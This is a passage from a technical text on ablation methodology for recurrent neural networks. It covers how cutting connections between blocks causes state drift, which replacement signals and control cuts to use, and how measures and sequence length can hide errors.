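Contracting blocks do not guarantee a contracting network either. Kozachkov and colleagues note that connecting two stable systems can produce an unstable one, even in the linear case. If that happens, the limit for the cut network still holds, but in a ReLU network the intact state can grow without limit, and $\delta$ grows with it. They also show that a continuous-time network contracts, however strong the weights between its blocks are, if both blocks contract in ordinary distance and every weight from A to B has a counterpart from B to A of equal size and opposite sign. Cutting strong weights of this kind would still change the states a great deal,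 because contraction only limits the gap to a size that depends on $\delta$.

Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, connect contraction to Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems. They calculate a critical link strength below which a system of contracting modules stays close to its modular approximation. Their example is a simulated building with two floors, two rooms per floor and an air-conditioning unit wired backwards, which drives the temperatures of two rooms on different floors apart. At half the critical strength, the building behaves as the approximation predicts. At 2.5 times the critical strength it has several possible resting states, and at five times it is often unstable.

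Like the small matrix $\hat A$ in the linear theory, this approximation keeps the links between the floors' averages, so it differs from cutting them. The simulation is still relevant because the links create resting states that the approximation does not predict. If a trained network stored information in such states, we could miss it by studying the blocks one at a time.

### Lyapunov exponents

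The norm $\rho$ describes the worst possible single step. A Lyapunov exponent describes the average over a long run. Start two copies of the same network a tiny distance $d_0$ apart, give them the same inputs, and let $d_t$ be their distance at step $t$. The largest exponent is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t \ln\frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

for almost every direction of the initial difference. A network of $n$ units has $n$ exponents, which describe growth or decay along different directions. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual reading of the largest one. If it is positive, nearby states separate exponentially and the dynamics are chaotic. If it is negative, they converge, and if it is about zero, small differences neither grow nor decay quickly. To compute the exponents, one follows tiny differences through the network's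 Jacobians, matrices that give the effect of a small change in the current state on the next state.

In a linear network that scales every direction by $\rho$, the exponent is $\ln\rho$, so the three cases in the table would have exponents of about −0.105, 0 and 0.049. In a tanh or ReLU network, the largest exponent of the cut network is at most $\ln\rho$ and often well below it. Dubinin and Effenberger (2024), in *Fading memory as inductive bias in residual recurrent networks*, call the corresponding regimes subcritical, critical and supercritical. They also warn that the limit that defines the exponent may not exist if the network's external input changes. Vogt, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, still treat the exponents as a practical tool for such networks.

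If the largest exponent is positive, almost any change will eventually separate the runs. At 5% growth per step, even a rounding error of one part in ten million reaches a size of 1 after about 330 steps. We could then learn little about the blocks from a large gap between the intact and cut networks at step 1,000.

A zero exponent is harder to interpret, because the exponent describes how two copies of one network separate, whereas the cutting test compares two different networks. The cut adds an error at every step, and with an exponent of zero these errors can accumulate. *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks* (Mo, 2026) analyses this for networks that store a continuous quantity, such as an angle, as a position on a ring of states. Suppose a small defect pushes the stored angle in the same direction everywhere on the ring. Two copies of the defective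 network drift around the ring together, so the distance between them stays bounded and the exponent is zero, but their distance from the correct angle grows in proportion to time.

If the push vanishes at some stable angle, the memory instead moves to that angle and stays there, whatever it stored originally. States near this angle converge, which erases the stored value and makes the exponent negative. The cut network therefore looks more stable by this measure, even though it has lost its memory. Comparing the exponents of the intact and the cut network thus cannot replace running them side by side.

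Mo also finds that the location of a defect matters as much as its size. A defect that acts directly on the stored quantity changes the local rate of forgetting in proportion to its size. A defect whose effect passes out of the memory into fading directions and back changes the rate in proportion to the square of its size, divided by how fast those directions fade. With a defect of size 0.01 and fading of 0.1 per step, the change is about 0.01 in the direct case and 0.001 in the indirect one. In trained networks that store an angle, Mo measured an exponent of 2.02 for the indirect case, close to the predicted 2. Mo inserted these defects rather than cutting blocks apart, but the effects of equal-sized cross-block weights could also depend on where they act.

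Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, are more reassuring about short runs. A continuous attractor is a connected set of states, such as the ring, in which a network can rest anywhere. A small disturbance destroys this property, and the long-run behaviour can take quite different forms. But a set of slow states survives. The network drifts along it at a speed that depends on the size of the disturbance, and its behaviour over finite times remains similar. Ságodi and colleagues conclude that memories stored in continuous attractors are functionally robust. That is compatible with Mo's result, as long as the task ends before the drift matters.

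### Errors that stay below a threshold

A network's output can stay correct while its state drifts. Suppose block A stores a value of 2 and loses 0.01 at each step, and block B returns exactly 0.01. The readout is "yes" as long as the value is above 1. If we cut the connection from B to A, the value after $t$ steps is $2 - 0.01t$. The output stays correct through step 99, when the value is 1.01, and becomes wrong at step 100, when the value reaches 1.00.

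An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would see 99 perfect steps and then a sudden failure. Measuring the distance between the states would reveal the problem from the first step, and by step 50 the distance is already 0.5. With a steady drift, the number of steps before failure is the distance to the threshold divided by the drift per step, so a drift ten times smaller delays the failure to step 1,000. If the network was trained on sequences of 50 steps, accuracy tests at that length would miss both failures.

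El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde measured a delay of this kind in intact networks in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022). They trained single-cell networks to judge, after every token, whether a sequence of opening and closing brackets was complete. To do this, a network has to add one for each opening bracket, subtract one for each closing bracket, and detect when the count returns to zero. Training sequences had at most 50 tokens. The ten LSTMs got practically 100% of sequences of 52 to 100 tokens right. On sequences of 1,000 tokens, they made at least one mistake in every sequence, the first at about token 917 on average.

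To find the cause, El-Naggar and colleagues tested sequences of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. The LSTMs mostly failed shortly before the end, which indicates that they subtracted slightly more for a closing bracket than they had added for an opening one. This mismatch causes no errors until the count nears zero. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) finds the same weakness in a single linear cell, the simplest possible case. It proves that exact counting requires two conditions and shows that trained cells generally do not meet them.

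These experiments show that per-step errors too small to affect accuracy at twice the training length can ruin it at 20 times that length, although they cut no connections and used single cells, which have no blocks to separate. Loss on short sequences, a finer measure than accuracy, explained about half of the variation in where the first mistake occurred across 60 LSTMs taken from different stages of training. For ReLU networks, it explained less than a tenth.

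### Errors that travel along a chain

An error can also stay hidden because it has not yet reached the readout. Suppose block A is a chain of 100 units, each passing its value to the next, and the readout uses only the last unit. At step 1, block B sends a single pulse into the first unit. The pulse reaches the readout at step 100 in the intact network but never enters the chain in the cut network, so the two outputs agree for 99 steps and then differ.

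The error here need not grow. If every weight in the chain is 1, the distance between the states stays constant until the pulse leaves the chain, then drops to zero. If every weight is 1.05, a pulse of size 1 grows to about 125 by the time it reaches the last unit. The eigenvalues of such a chain are all zero, so we can tell from them that activity eventually dies out, but not that it first grows for 99 steps.

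Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-Normal Dynamics*, found traces of such chains in trained networks. They started from recurrent matrices without a chain, either scaled identity matrices or random orthogonal ones (which preserve the length of every vector). They trained the networks to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750, or to classify digits from scrambled pixels, as in Li's experiments. After training, they gave each network one pulse of input, let it run for 100 steps without further input, and ordered the units by when their activity peaked. On average, connections from earlier-peaking to later-peaking units were stronger than those in the opposite direction. This asymmetry was absent or much weaker before training.

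Training may produce chains because of their memory capacity. According to earlier theory that Orhan and Pitkow summarize, the amount of information a noisy linear chain can hold about past inputs grows with the number of units, which is not true of an orthogonal network. But the trained networks were far from pure chains, in which each unit connects only to the next. In LSTMs, the pattern appeared only in the weights that compute new content for the memory cell, not in the three sets of weights that control the gates.

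Later evidence is mixed. *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023) describes networks in which waves of activity move across the hidden units at about one unit per step. When the initial recurrent weights were random, the waves appeared only through training. In an ordinary recurrent network used for comparison, activity stayed in place and faded, even after the units were sorted by when their activity peaked.

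None of this work cut a chain or measured how long an error took to reach the output. The results make hidden delays plausible but don't show how common they are. In a pure chain of 100 units, a signal that moves one unit per step takes at most 99 steps to cross. Longer delays require units that hold the signal for more than one step before passing it on.

### Links that only rare inputs use

Some connections may carry nothing until a particular input arrives. Suppose a ReLU unit in B turns on only when it receives a special token, which occurs on average once in 1,000 steps. It then changes a value stored in A from 0 to 1 for the rest of the sequence. Before the token arrives, cutting the unit's connection to A has no effect on states or outputs. A $\delta$ measured on sequences without the token is zero, and so is the limit on the gap, however strong the connection is.

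A test with 20 sequences of 50 steps each has about a 37% chance of never including the token. In each sequence, the gap is zero until the token arrives and 1 afterwards, but averaging can hide this jump. The average gap over many sequences is $1 - 0.999^t$, which is about 0.05 at step 50, 0.10 at step 100 and 0.63 at step 1,000. At first this looks just like a steady accumulation of 0.001 per step.

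Longer sequences reveal such a link only because they are more likely to contain the token. If the experimenter places the token at step 5, the gap appears almost immediately, so ten steps are enough.

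## What replaces the cut input, and what the result is compared with

The upper limit on the gap is proportional to $\delta$, the difference between the input that the cut removes and whatever the experimenter puts in its place. If B sends A a steady 0.05 and the experimenter substitutes a steady 0.05, $\delta$ is zero. With no substitute, $\delta$ is 0.05 at every step. The same cut can therefore look harmless or damaging depending on the replacement, and a divergence curve is hard to judge without knowing the replacement and comparing the curve with one from another cut.

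### What each replacement removes

Let $s_t = W_{AB}h^B_t$ be the signal that reaches A from B at step $t$. It splits into a constant, a part that depends only on the step number, and a part that is specific to the sequence:

$$s_t = m + (m_t - m) + (s_t - m_t)$$

Here $m$ is the average signal over all sequences and steps, and $m_t$ is the average over sequences at step $t$.

| Replacement for $s_t$ | What A loses | Question it answers |
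|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including the constant | Can A run with no input from B? |
| Average over the data, $m$ | Timing and sequence-specific parts | Does A use any variation in B's signal? |
| Average at each step, $m_t$ | Sequence-specific part | Does A use B's information about this particular sequence? |
| Recording from a different sequence | Sequence-specific part, with a wrong one in its place | Does A follow B's signal when it doesn't fit the input? |
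| Recording from the same sequence | Nothing | Does the code work? |

The choice between the two averages matters if B's activity changes in the same way during every run. Suppose B's signal climbs steadily from 0 to 0.1 over 100 steps, and A uses it to time its answer. Clamping to $m$ removes the climb, but clamping to $m_t$ keeps it. A small gap with $m_t$ would then not mean that A can do without B, because A still receives B's timing signal. Clamping to $m_t$ over 1,000 steps also requires intact runs of that length to compute the averages.

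Clamping to $m$ still leaves an interpreter with separate blocks. The constant can simply join A's offset, which becomes $b_A + m$.

### A lost constant can look like lost information

Suppose block A has one linear unit that keeps 0.95 of its value at each step and receives an average of 0.05 per step from block B. The unit's value settles around 1. Zeroing the connection makes the value fall from 1 to 0.77 after 5 steps and to 0.05 after 60. Clamping B's signal to its average keeps the value at 1 and removes only the signal's fluctuations.

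Now suppose B sends 0.06 at every step in half of the sequences and 0.04 in the other half, so its signal carries one bit. The intact unit moves towards 1.2 or 0.8. Zeroing the signal eventually produces an error of 1.2 or 0.8, with a mean square of 1.04. Clamping it to its average produces an error of 0.2 in both cases, with a mean square of 0.04. About 96% of the squared error after zeroing therefore comes from removing the constant average of B's signal. If B always sent 0.05, its signal would carry no information, but zeroing it would still produce an error of 1.

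*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the same split for attention heads in language models. Zeroing a head removes both its average output and the variation around it, while clamping removes only the variation. The study still used zeroing because the averages it tried often did not distinguish one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect of zeroing as evidence that the heads are necessary only in the sense tested by removing them completely.

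The choice between zeroing and clamping matters more when the average is further from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in seven language models. In five of them, the units' average activity was close to zero, and the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages often differed from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. One would expect more disagreement in ReLU networks than in tanh networks, because a ReLU unit's activity can't average zero unless the unit is always off. An experimenter can compute $m$ before cutting anything to see how much the choice is likely to matter.

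In the cutting test, replacing the cross-block weights with their average wouldn't separate the blocks, because B's activity would still reach A through the new weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing weights with the average of the whole weight matrix gave nearly the same results as setting them to zero, because that average was tiny.

The average isn't always a natural signal either. In Kononov and colleagues' ring network, averaging the bump over all its positions gives flat activity, which may never occur in a real run. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose searching for the constant that does the least damage. They distinguish deletion, where the model loses information, from "spoofing", where the replacement value misleads the later computation. Any damage beyond the best constant's must come from spoofing,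 because the best constant also contains no information about the input.

Li and Janson compared replacement values in GPT-2-small, using sentences in which the model has to name the right person. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the average. If the same holds for signals between blocks, most of the gap measured after zeroing them could be an artefact of the replacement. The best constant may also differ between a horizon of 10 steps and one of 1,000, so an experimenter would have to report the horizon used to choose it.

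Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how far a system is more than its parts, handles cut inputs in other ways. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* feeds independent noise into the cut connections. *Upper bounds for integrated information* averages the outcome over the possible states of the disconnected unit, which differs from averaging the signal. For example, if a ReLU unit receives +1 half the time and −1 the other half, its average output is 0.5, but its output for the average signal, 0, is 0.

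### Recordings from other sequences

A recording from a different sequence has realistic fluctuations, but they are unrelated to the current input. In the one-bit example, half of the recordings carry the right bit and cause no error. The other half cause an error of 0.4, so the mean squared error is 0.08, twice that of clamping to the average. In any linear block, an unrelated recording causes twice the mean squared error of clamping to $m_t$, because A loses the correct variation and also receives unrelated variation.

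Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters when the correct answer is known. Xie wrote a program that chooses among four options based on past rewards, then trained several models to predict its choices, including GRUs (gated recurrent units, simpler relatives of the LSTM) and Transformers, which are not recurrent. Xie also tested two valid replacements for the rewards in the program's own formula. Using the rewards of a different simulated participant raised the formula's prediction loss by 2.060, while setting every reward to 50, the middle of the scale, raised it by 1.043.

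In the trained GRUs, substituting another participant's rewards raised the loss by 0.502, more than the 0.470 from deleting the rewards. In the trained Transformers, deletion did more harm, raising the loss by 0.220 compared with 0.094 for substitution. Deletion also raised the Transformers' loss by 0.257 on choices that did not depend on rewards. Xie changed the inputs to whole models rather than signals between blocks, but the measured effect of a cut also depends on what replaces the signal, so it is not a general measure of how much A depends on B.

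Recordings can also create combinations of states that never occur in the intact network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that enough mixing of this kind produces states outside the natural set unless that set is an axis-aligned box.

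This is harmless if the next weights cancel the difference, but it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose A and B both track whether a bracket is open, and a ReLU unit in A switches on only when the two disagree. The unit stays off in every intact run, but a recording from another sequence can switch it on. The resulting error would come from a mechanism that plays no part in the task.

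A recording can change the answer for a legitimate reason even if A doesn't need the connection. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that replacing any one of several signals can flip a decision even when removing any one of them does not. For example, suppose two signals each contribute −0.5 to a sum whose sign determines the answer. Removing either one leaves −0.5 and the same answer. If one of them contributes +1 in another sequence, substituting that value makes the sum +0.5 and flips the answer.

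### A recording from the same sequence

With a recording of B from the same sequence, block A in the cut network follows

$$\hat h^A_{t+1} = f(W_{AA}\hat h^A_t + s_t + U_A x_t + b_A)$$

This is the rule that A follows in the intact network, with the same $s_t$. Both copies start from the same state, so they agree at every step. Apart from rounding, the gap is zero however much A depends on B, even if A only copies B.

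A gap of zero is therefore not evidence of independence, but a nonzero gap means there is a mistake, such as playing the recording back one step late. Xie used a related check on a language model and found a fault. Deleting rewards should not have changed the log probability of the first choice, which comes before all of them, but it did, by up to 0.0952. Xie discarded those runs and repeated them with a fixed input length, which removed the discrepancy.

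The same recording becomes informative if the experimenter also changes A's starting state. B can no longer react to A, so the run shows whether A corrects the change by itself.

### Cutting one direction at a time

An experimenter can also cut each direction separately. Cutting only the input from B to A leaves B receiving A's output, so B changes only because A has changed. Only B's curve is new, because A receives the same replacement input as when both directions are cut and so has the same states.

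In the two-unit linear example, where each unit passes 0.01 of its value to the other, unit 2 reaches 0.434 by step 100 in the intact network but stays at zero after a full cut. With only the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 cut, it reaches 0.370. Most of its activity at step 100 therefore comes from signals that crossed from unit 1 once, and only 0.064 depends on signals that went back to unit 1 and returned. By step 500, unit 2 is at 0.033 with this one-way cut, compared with 0.500 in the intact network, so nearly all of its activity depends on the return path.

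*System Integrated Information* formalizes one-way cuts as directional partitions, in which each part of a system loses its inputs, its outputs or both. Under its theory, a system counts as a single whole only if every part both affects the rest and is affected by it, so a one-way dependence would not be enough.

### Gated networks need the cut in every gate

An LSTM computes three gates, which control how much new content enters a unit's memory, how much old content stays and how much the unit passes on. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the equations, with a separate recurrent matrix for each gate. A further matrix computes the new content, so an LSTM has four recurrent matrices. A GRU has two gates and therefore three recurrent matrices. The experimenter has to cut the cross-block weights in every one of these matrices.

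Suppose the gate that decides how much memory a unit in A keeps receives 2.2 from its own block and offset, and 2.4 from B. The gate's activation function turns the total of 4.6 into 0.99, so the unit keeps 99% of its memory per step. If the experimenter cuts only the matrix for new content, B still controls how long A remembers. If the experimenter also zeroes the gate's connections from B, the total is 2.2 and the unit keeps only 90% per step. After 60 steps, 0.2% of the memory remains instead of 55%. This happens even if B always sends 2.4 and therefore provides no information, so the difference between zeroing and clamping can be especially large in gates.

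In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) cut connections inside a trained network of this type that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its hidden units form channels that each cover the whole board, and weights between channels feed the three gates and the new content. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the intact network soon settled on one. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes remained active. This shows what those weights do on that level, but the cut separated only two groups of channels, not the whole network.

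The Sokoban network has three recurrent layers, and the last feeds back into the first. A cut confined to one layer would therefore still let signals pass between the blocks through the other layers.

### Routes that remain after the cut

Both blocks still receive the same external input after the cut, and A may be able to reconstruct B's signal from that input. A small gap then means that A can function without receiving B's signal, but A may still have used it in the intact network.

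Normalisation across units lets one block influence another even when no weights connect them. Some networks rescale the whole hidden state at each step to keep its overall size fixed. As a simplified example, let block A have the value 3 and block B the value 4, and divide both by their joint length of 5. A becomes 0.6. If B drops to 0, the length is 3 and A becomes 1. The experimenter can prevent this by reusing the scaling factors from the intact run or by normalising each block separately, though separate normalisation also changes the network in other ways.

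Outputs can also return as inputs. When a network generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and a game-playing network changes the board with every move. B can then affect A through the output even when all cross-block weights are zero. Feeding both networks the same recorded inputs prevents this, as Xie did by keeping the original choices in place. But the test then no longer shows how the cut network would behave when its own outputs determine what comes next. Taufeeque and colleagues' solve rates in Sokoban include the effect of the network's own moves on its later inputs.

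### How much damage any cut would do

A gap of 0.3 at step 200 is hard to judge on its own, partly because even uncut runs can separate. Removing other weights from the same network gives a useful comparison. In *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks*, Jarne and Laje (2019) removed increasing numbers of connections from ten networks of 50 tanh units by zeroing recurrent weights, starting with the smallest in absolute value, without retraining. The networks had learned logical AND, giving a high output only when pulses arrived on both inputs.

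When Jarne and Laje removed the smallest 14% of the weights, the output clearly deteriorated, and at 20% the networks no longer worked. When they instead removed a narrow band of weights at a time, such as those between the 13th and 14th percentiles, the output deteriorated only if the band contained somewhat larger weights. They concluded that the cumulative effect of removing connections mattered more than the size of the largest connection removed.

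This counts against judging cross-block weights by their size. If the weights were roughly normally distributed, the smallest 14% would make up only about 0.15% of the sum of squared weights. Dividing 50 units into two equal blocks puts 1,250 of the 2,500 weights between the blocks, so a full cut removes many connections even if each is tiny.

The networks in this experiment were not divided into blocks, however, and Jarne and Laje did not compare removing small weights with removing random ones. In at least some of the networks, the units settled at nonzero values after the pulses. Setting weights to zero therefore removed constant inputs, and their loss may have caused some of the damage.

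#### Random partitions

One control is to sort the units into random blocks of the same sizes as the suspected ones and cut the connections between them, which removes the same number of weights. If the suspected blocks are real, cutting between them should cause less drift than nearly all of the random cuts.

Two studies show why the control should alter as many units as the test does. Taufeeque and colleagues reset the stored values of 59 channels that represent the planned path, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Resetting the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Resetting a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so most of the difference remained when the numbers were equal. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, clamping the selected units to an average reduced performance by 7.88%, but clamping random units reduced it by 5.82%. Without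 that control, one might have attributed the whole drop to the selected units.

Such comparisons work best within one network. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) skipped entire layers in one model and zeroed individual components in another, and warns against comparing effect sizes across the two. For the same reason, a gap in an LSTM, where the cut affects four matrices, cannot be compared directly with a gap in a simple tanh network.

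#### Removing weight inside the blocks

A random partition usually cuts strong connections, so the chosen partition may cause less drift than a random one only because its cross-block weights are small. A stricter control is to remove weights of equal total size from inside the blocks. Given Jarne and Laje's result, the number of weights removed should match too. If the weights inside the blocks are all too large for this, the experimenter can reduce some of them by the sizes of the cut weights instead.

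In the two-unit example, the cut removes the two connections between the units, each with a weight of 0.01. The control keeps those connections and reduces each unit's weight on itself from 0.99 to 0.98. At step 100, the distance from the intact state is 0.48 after the cut and 0.45 in the control. Total activity is 0.366 in both cases, compared with 1 in the intact network. Removing the connections between the units therefore changes the state about as much as removing the same amount of weight within them.

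#### Brief retraining

The last control is to train the cut network briefly with the cross-block weights fixed at zero. If the damage came from losing a constant input, training can restore that constant by adjusting the offsets. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* cites a similar case in songbirds, where temporarily silencing one region impaired behaviour only because it disturbed a second region, and the behaviour recovered once the second region adjusted its activity.

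The two kinds of test gave different losses in Xie's results. A language model fine-tuned with access to the rewards had a loss of 0.392. Giving it another participant's rewards raised the loss to 0.586, but a copy fine-tuned without rewards had a loss of 0.475.

Recovery doesn't prove that the original blocks were independent, because the cut network may have learned a new way to do the task. Keeping the retraining short reduces this risk compared with training from the start without the links. Retraining only the offsets reduces it further, because offsets can restore a constant but can't carry information about the current sequence. The intact network should receive the same extra training, in case that alone improves its performance. The experimenter then has to compare outputs rather than hidden states, because retraining can change the hidden states without changing the outputs.

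## How drift is measured and how long the sequences must be

After choosing a replacement signal and a control cut, an experimenter must also choose which distance measure to plot and for how many time steps. Either choice can make the same cut look harmless or damaging.

### Five measures and their blind spots

In the table, $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the intact and the cut network assign to each possible output.

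| Measure | Formula | What a small value can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance in a block | $\lVert h^A_t-\hat h^A_t\rVert \,/\, \lVert h^A_t\rVert$ | Loss of a small signal on top of a large constant |
| Distance scaled by unrelated runs | $\lVert h_t-\hat h_t\rVert$ divided by the average distance between intact runs on different inputs | An error in the one direction that the task uses |
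| Readout distance | $\lVert V(h_t-\hat h_t)\rVert$ | An error that reaches the readout later |
| Total variation between outputs | $\tfrac12\sum_i\lvert p_i-q_i\rvert$ | Rare large errors, once averaged |
| Task accuracy | Share of correct answers | Drift that has not yet changed an answer |

Drift should be measured separately for each block because some blocks can be much more active than others. Suppose block A's state has norm 10 and block B's has norm 0.1. If the cut silences B and leaves A unchanged, the gap between the original and cut states is 1% of the whole state's norm but 100% of B's. A silent ReLU block has norm zero, which makes the ratio undefined, so dividing the average gap by the average norm is safer than averaging the ratios.

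Even within one block, information can be lost when the relative distance is small. Suppose a unit holds 10.1 in half of the sequences and 9.9 in the other half, and the cut swaps the two values. The relative distance is about 2%. Two unrelated intact runs differ by only 0.1 on average, because half of all pairs hold the same value, so the scaled distance is 0.2 divided by 0.1, or 2. At a scaled distance of 1, the cut network would already be as far from the intact one as a typical run on a different input. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar scaling for networks that repeat a sequence a given number of times. Average states at the same count were 0.109 times as far apart as those at neighbouring counts, a ratio that is easier to interpret than a raw distance.

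Only some errors in the hidden state change the current output. If 100 units feed a single output, 99 independent directions of error leave it unchanged at that step. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ranked the rows of a language model's recurrent state by how strongly an error in each would affect the next readout, then rounded one group of rows at a time to 4 bits. Rounding higher-ranked groups generally raised perplexity more. The ranking covers only the next readout, so it would miss an error that passes through several units before affecting the output.

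For networks that output probabilities, one can compare the two distributions directly. Total variation runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, has no upper limit and becomes very large when the cut network gives almost no probability to an output that is likely under the intact network. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses it to compare intact and ablated language models, averaged over all the words of an answer. Averaging can hide the effect of a lost memory. If total variation is 0.9 at one step in 1,000 and zero elsewhere, the mean is 0.0009.

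*Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Hanwen Jiang, 2026) shows the same dilution in a comparison of two training methods. On government reports of 32,000 tokens, the methods differed by 0.010 in average loss, but by 0.044 on tokens that depend on distant context. A cutting test should therefore separately report the outputs that depend on memory.

Accuracy can be the least sensitive measure. Yuhang Jiang (2026), in *When Dynamic Scaling Fails*, rounded the recurrent state of trained language models to a few bits after every step, which adds a small error each time but cuts no connections. With the best uniform 4-bit scheme, the smallest model could still retrieve a planted fact, but its perplexity on ordinary text after 2,048 steps was 7.8 times the intact model's. Results also vary by task. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DAMP*, stored another model's recurrent state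 in 8 bits, and accuracy fell from 85.5% to 18.5% on the AIME mathematics competition but only from 84.7% to 83.9% on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

Changes in the hidden states can also be a poor guide to changes in the output. Under one of Yuhang Jiang's rounding schemes, the average length of the state grew from 17 to tens of thousands. A correction brought it back to 21 but removed only a third of the extra prediction loss. In one model in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, the change in the hidden state's size at a layer predicted some of the accuracy lost by removing that layer (a correlation of 0.547), but a KL divergence computed from intermediate states did not (−0.070). It is therefore safer to measure both the states and the outputs than either alone.

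### A lag can look like a large error

Suppose the intact network's state moves around a circle of radius 1 once every 20 steps, and the cut network's state moves around the same circle once every 20.2 steps. If both start at the same point, the distance between them is 0.31 at step 100 and reaches its maximum of 2 at step 1,010, when they are on opposite sides. At step 2,020 the cut network is a full turn behind and the distance is zero again.

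An experimenter who measured only at step 1,010 would conclude that the cut had destroyed the state, and one who measured only at step 2,020 would conclude that it had done nothing. To identify a lag, one can search over small time shifts:

$$\min_{|s|\le S}\ \lVert h_{t+s}-\hat h_t\rVert$$

At step 1,010, the cut network's state equals the intact network's state at step 1,000, so the distance between them is zero after a ten-step shift. The shift is then the useful result, because it grows by about one step every 100 steps.

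Whether the lag matters depends on the task. It makes a network fail if the network has to give a signal at exactly step 1,010, but not if it only has to keep oscillating. The shifted distance is also less useful when new input arrives at every step, because a state that would have been right ten steps ago may be wrong for the current input.

### The one-step test and the free run

A cheaper test resets the cut network to the intact state before every step and records the error after that step:

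$$\tilde h_{t+1} = f(D h_t + U x_t + b)$$

The one-step error is at most $\lVert E h_t\rVert$, the size of the removed input. The resets eliminate the other term, $D(h_t-\hat h_t)$, through which errors accumulate in a free run. Two blocks can therefore have the same one-step error even if old errors fade quickly in one and persist in the other.

Zhang and colleagues derive the same two terms for a rounded recurrent state and call them local error and accumulated error. Data from Yao and colleagues suggest how much accumulated error can matter. They rounded the states of all 2,304 recurrent heads (separate memories within the layers) of a 27-billion-parameter model to 6 bits. Heads that kept information longer tended to accumulate larger errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.80.

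*Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) notes that errors from different steps can partly cancel in a model of physical motion. Rounding errors tend not to cancel. *LeapQuant* (2026) explains that rounding a recurrent state discards part of each small update, so the errors are correlated and add up.

The one-step test is still useful for finding where an error starts. If a link carries a signal only when a special token arrives, the one-step error is zero except at that token, while the free-run gap may persist long afterwards. Resetting every $k$ steps is an intermediate test, and repeating it with larger $k$ shows how errors build up from many starting points.

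Researchers can also separate damage stored in the state from damage the cut causes at the moment of measurement. Yuhang Jiang rounded the state for a while, then stopped before scoring the model's predictions, so any remaining loss came from the stored state. After 512 steps, this loss was 0.45 nats higher with a rounding scale recalculated at every step than with a fixed scale. After 2,048 steps, it was 2.95 nats higher. (Each additional nat of loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.) Researchers cutting connections between blocks could do the same by reconnecting the blocks just before scoring.

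When a network's outputs return as its inputs, errors have a further way to compound. *ROTE* (2026) gives the probability of producing $k$ symbols without a mistake as

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-\epsilon_j)$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is the chance of an error at symbol $j$ if all earlier ones were right. With a constant 1% chance, only 37% of 100-symbol sequences come out perfect. A high accuracy measured on correct inputs is therefore compatible with poor long outputs.

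### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the intact network preserves a value of 1, while the cut network loses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it per step. After $t$ steps the loss is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. If the experimenter can detect losses of 5% or more, the loss shows after

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.95}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.051}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ this is about 52 steps, and for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ about 513. A clean test over 50 steps thus does not rule out a loss of 0.1% per step, which would erase 63% of the memory by step 1,000.

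The guarantee for a longer run depends only on how many times longer than the test it is. If the loss is just under 5% at the end of the test, a steady loss can reach almost 10% at twice that length, 40% at ten times and 99% at 100 times.

A finer detection limit can partly replace longer sequences. With a limit of 0.5% instead of 5%, a loss of 0.001 per step becomes detectable after 6 steps. Simulated networks have little or no noise, so one can often measure differences in hidden states far more finely than this. The 5% limit is more realistic for accuracy or any other output measure that varies between sequences.

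However, extrapolating from a short, precise measurement assumes that the loss stays steady. Errors that grow exponentially, signals still travelling along a chain, and links that only rare inputs use can each break this assumption.

Some failures in Yuhang Jiang's experiments came without early signs. Jiang fed the same text to the intact and the rounded model and recorded the first step at which the rounded model disagreed with a highly confident prediction by the intact model. A prediction counted as highly confident if the first choice was at least about 3,000 times as probable as the second. Under the best scheme, the smaller of two models failed on 1 of 30 articles within 512 steps and on 11 within 2,048. The larger one failed on none within 512 steps and on 12 within 2,048. Survival curves fitted to the first 256 steps were off by well over a factor of two at step 2,048.

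Even with no failures in 30 independent sequences, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Choosing the lengths

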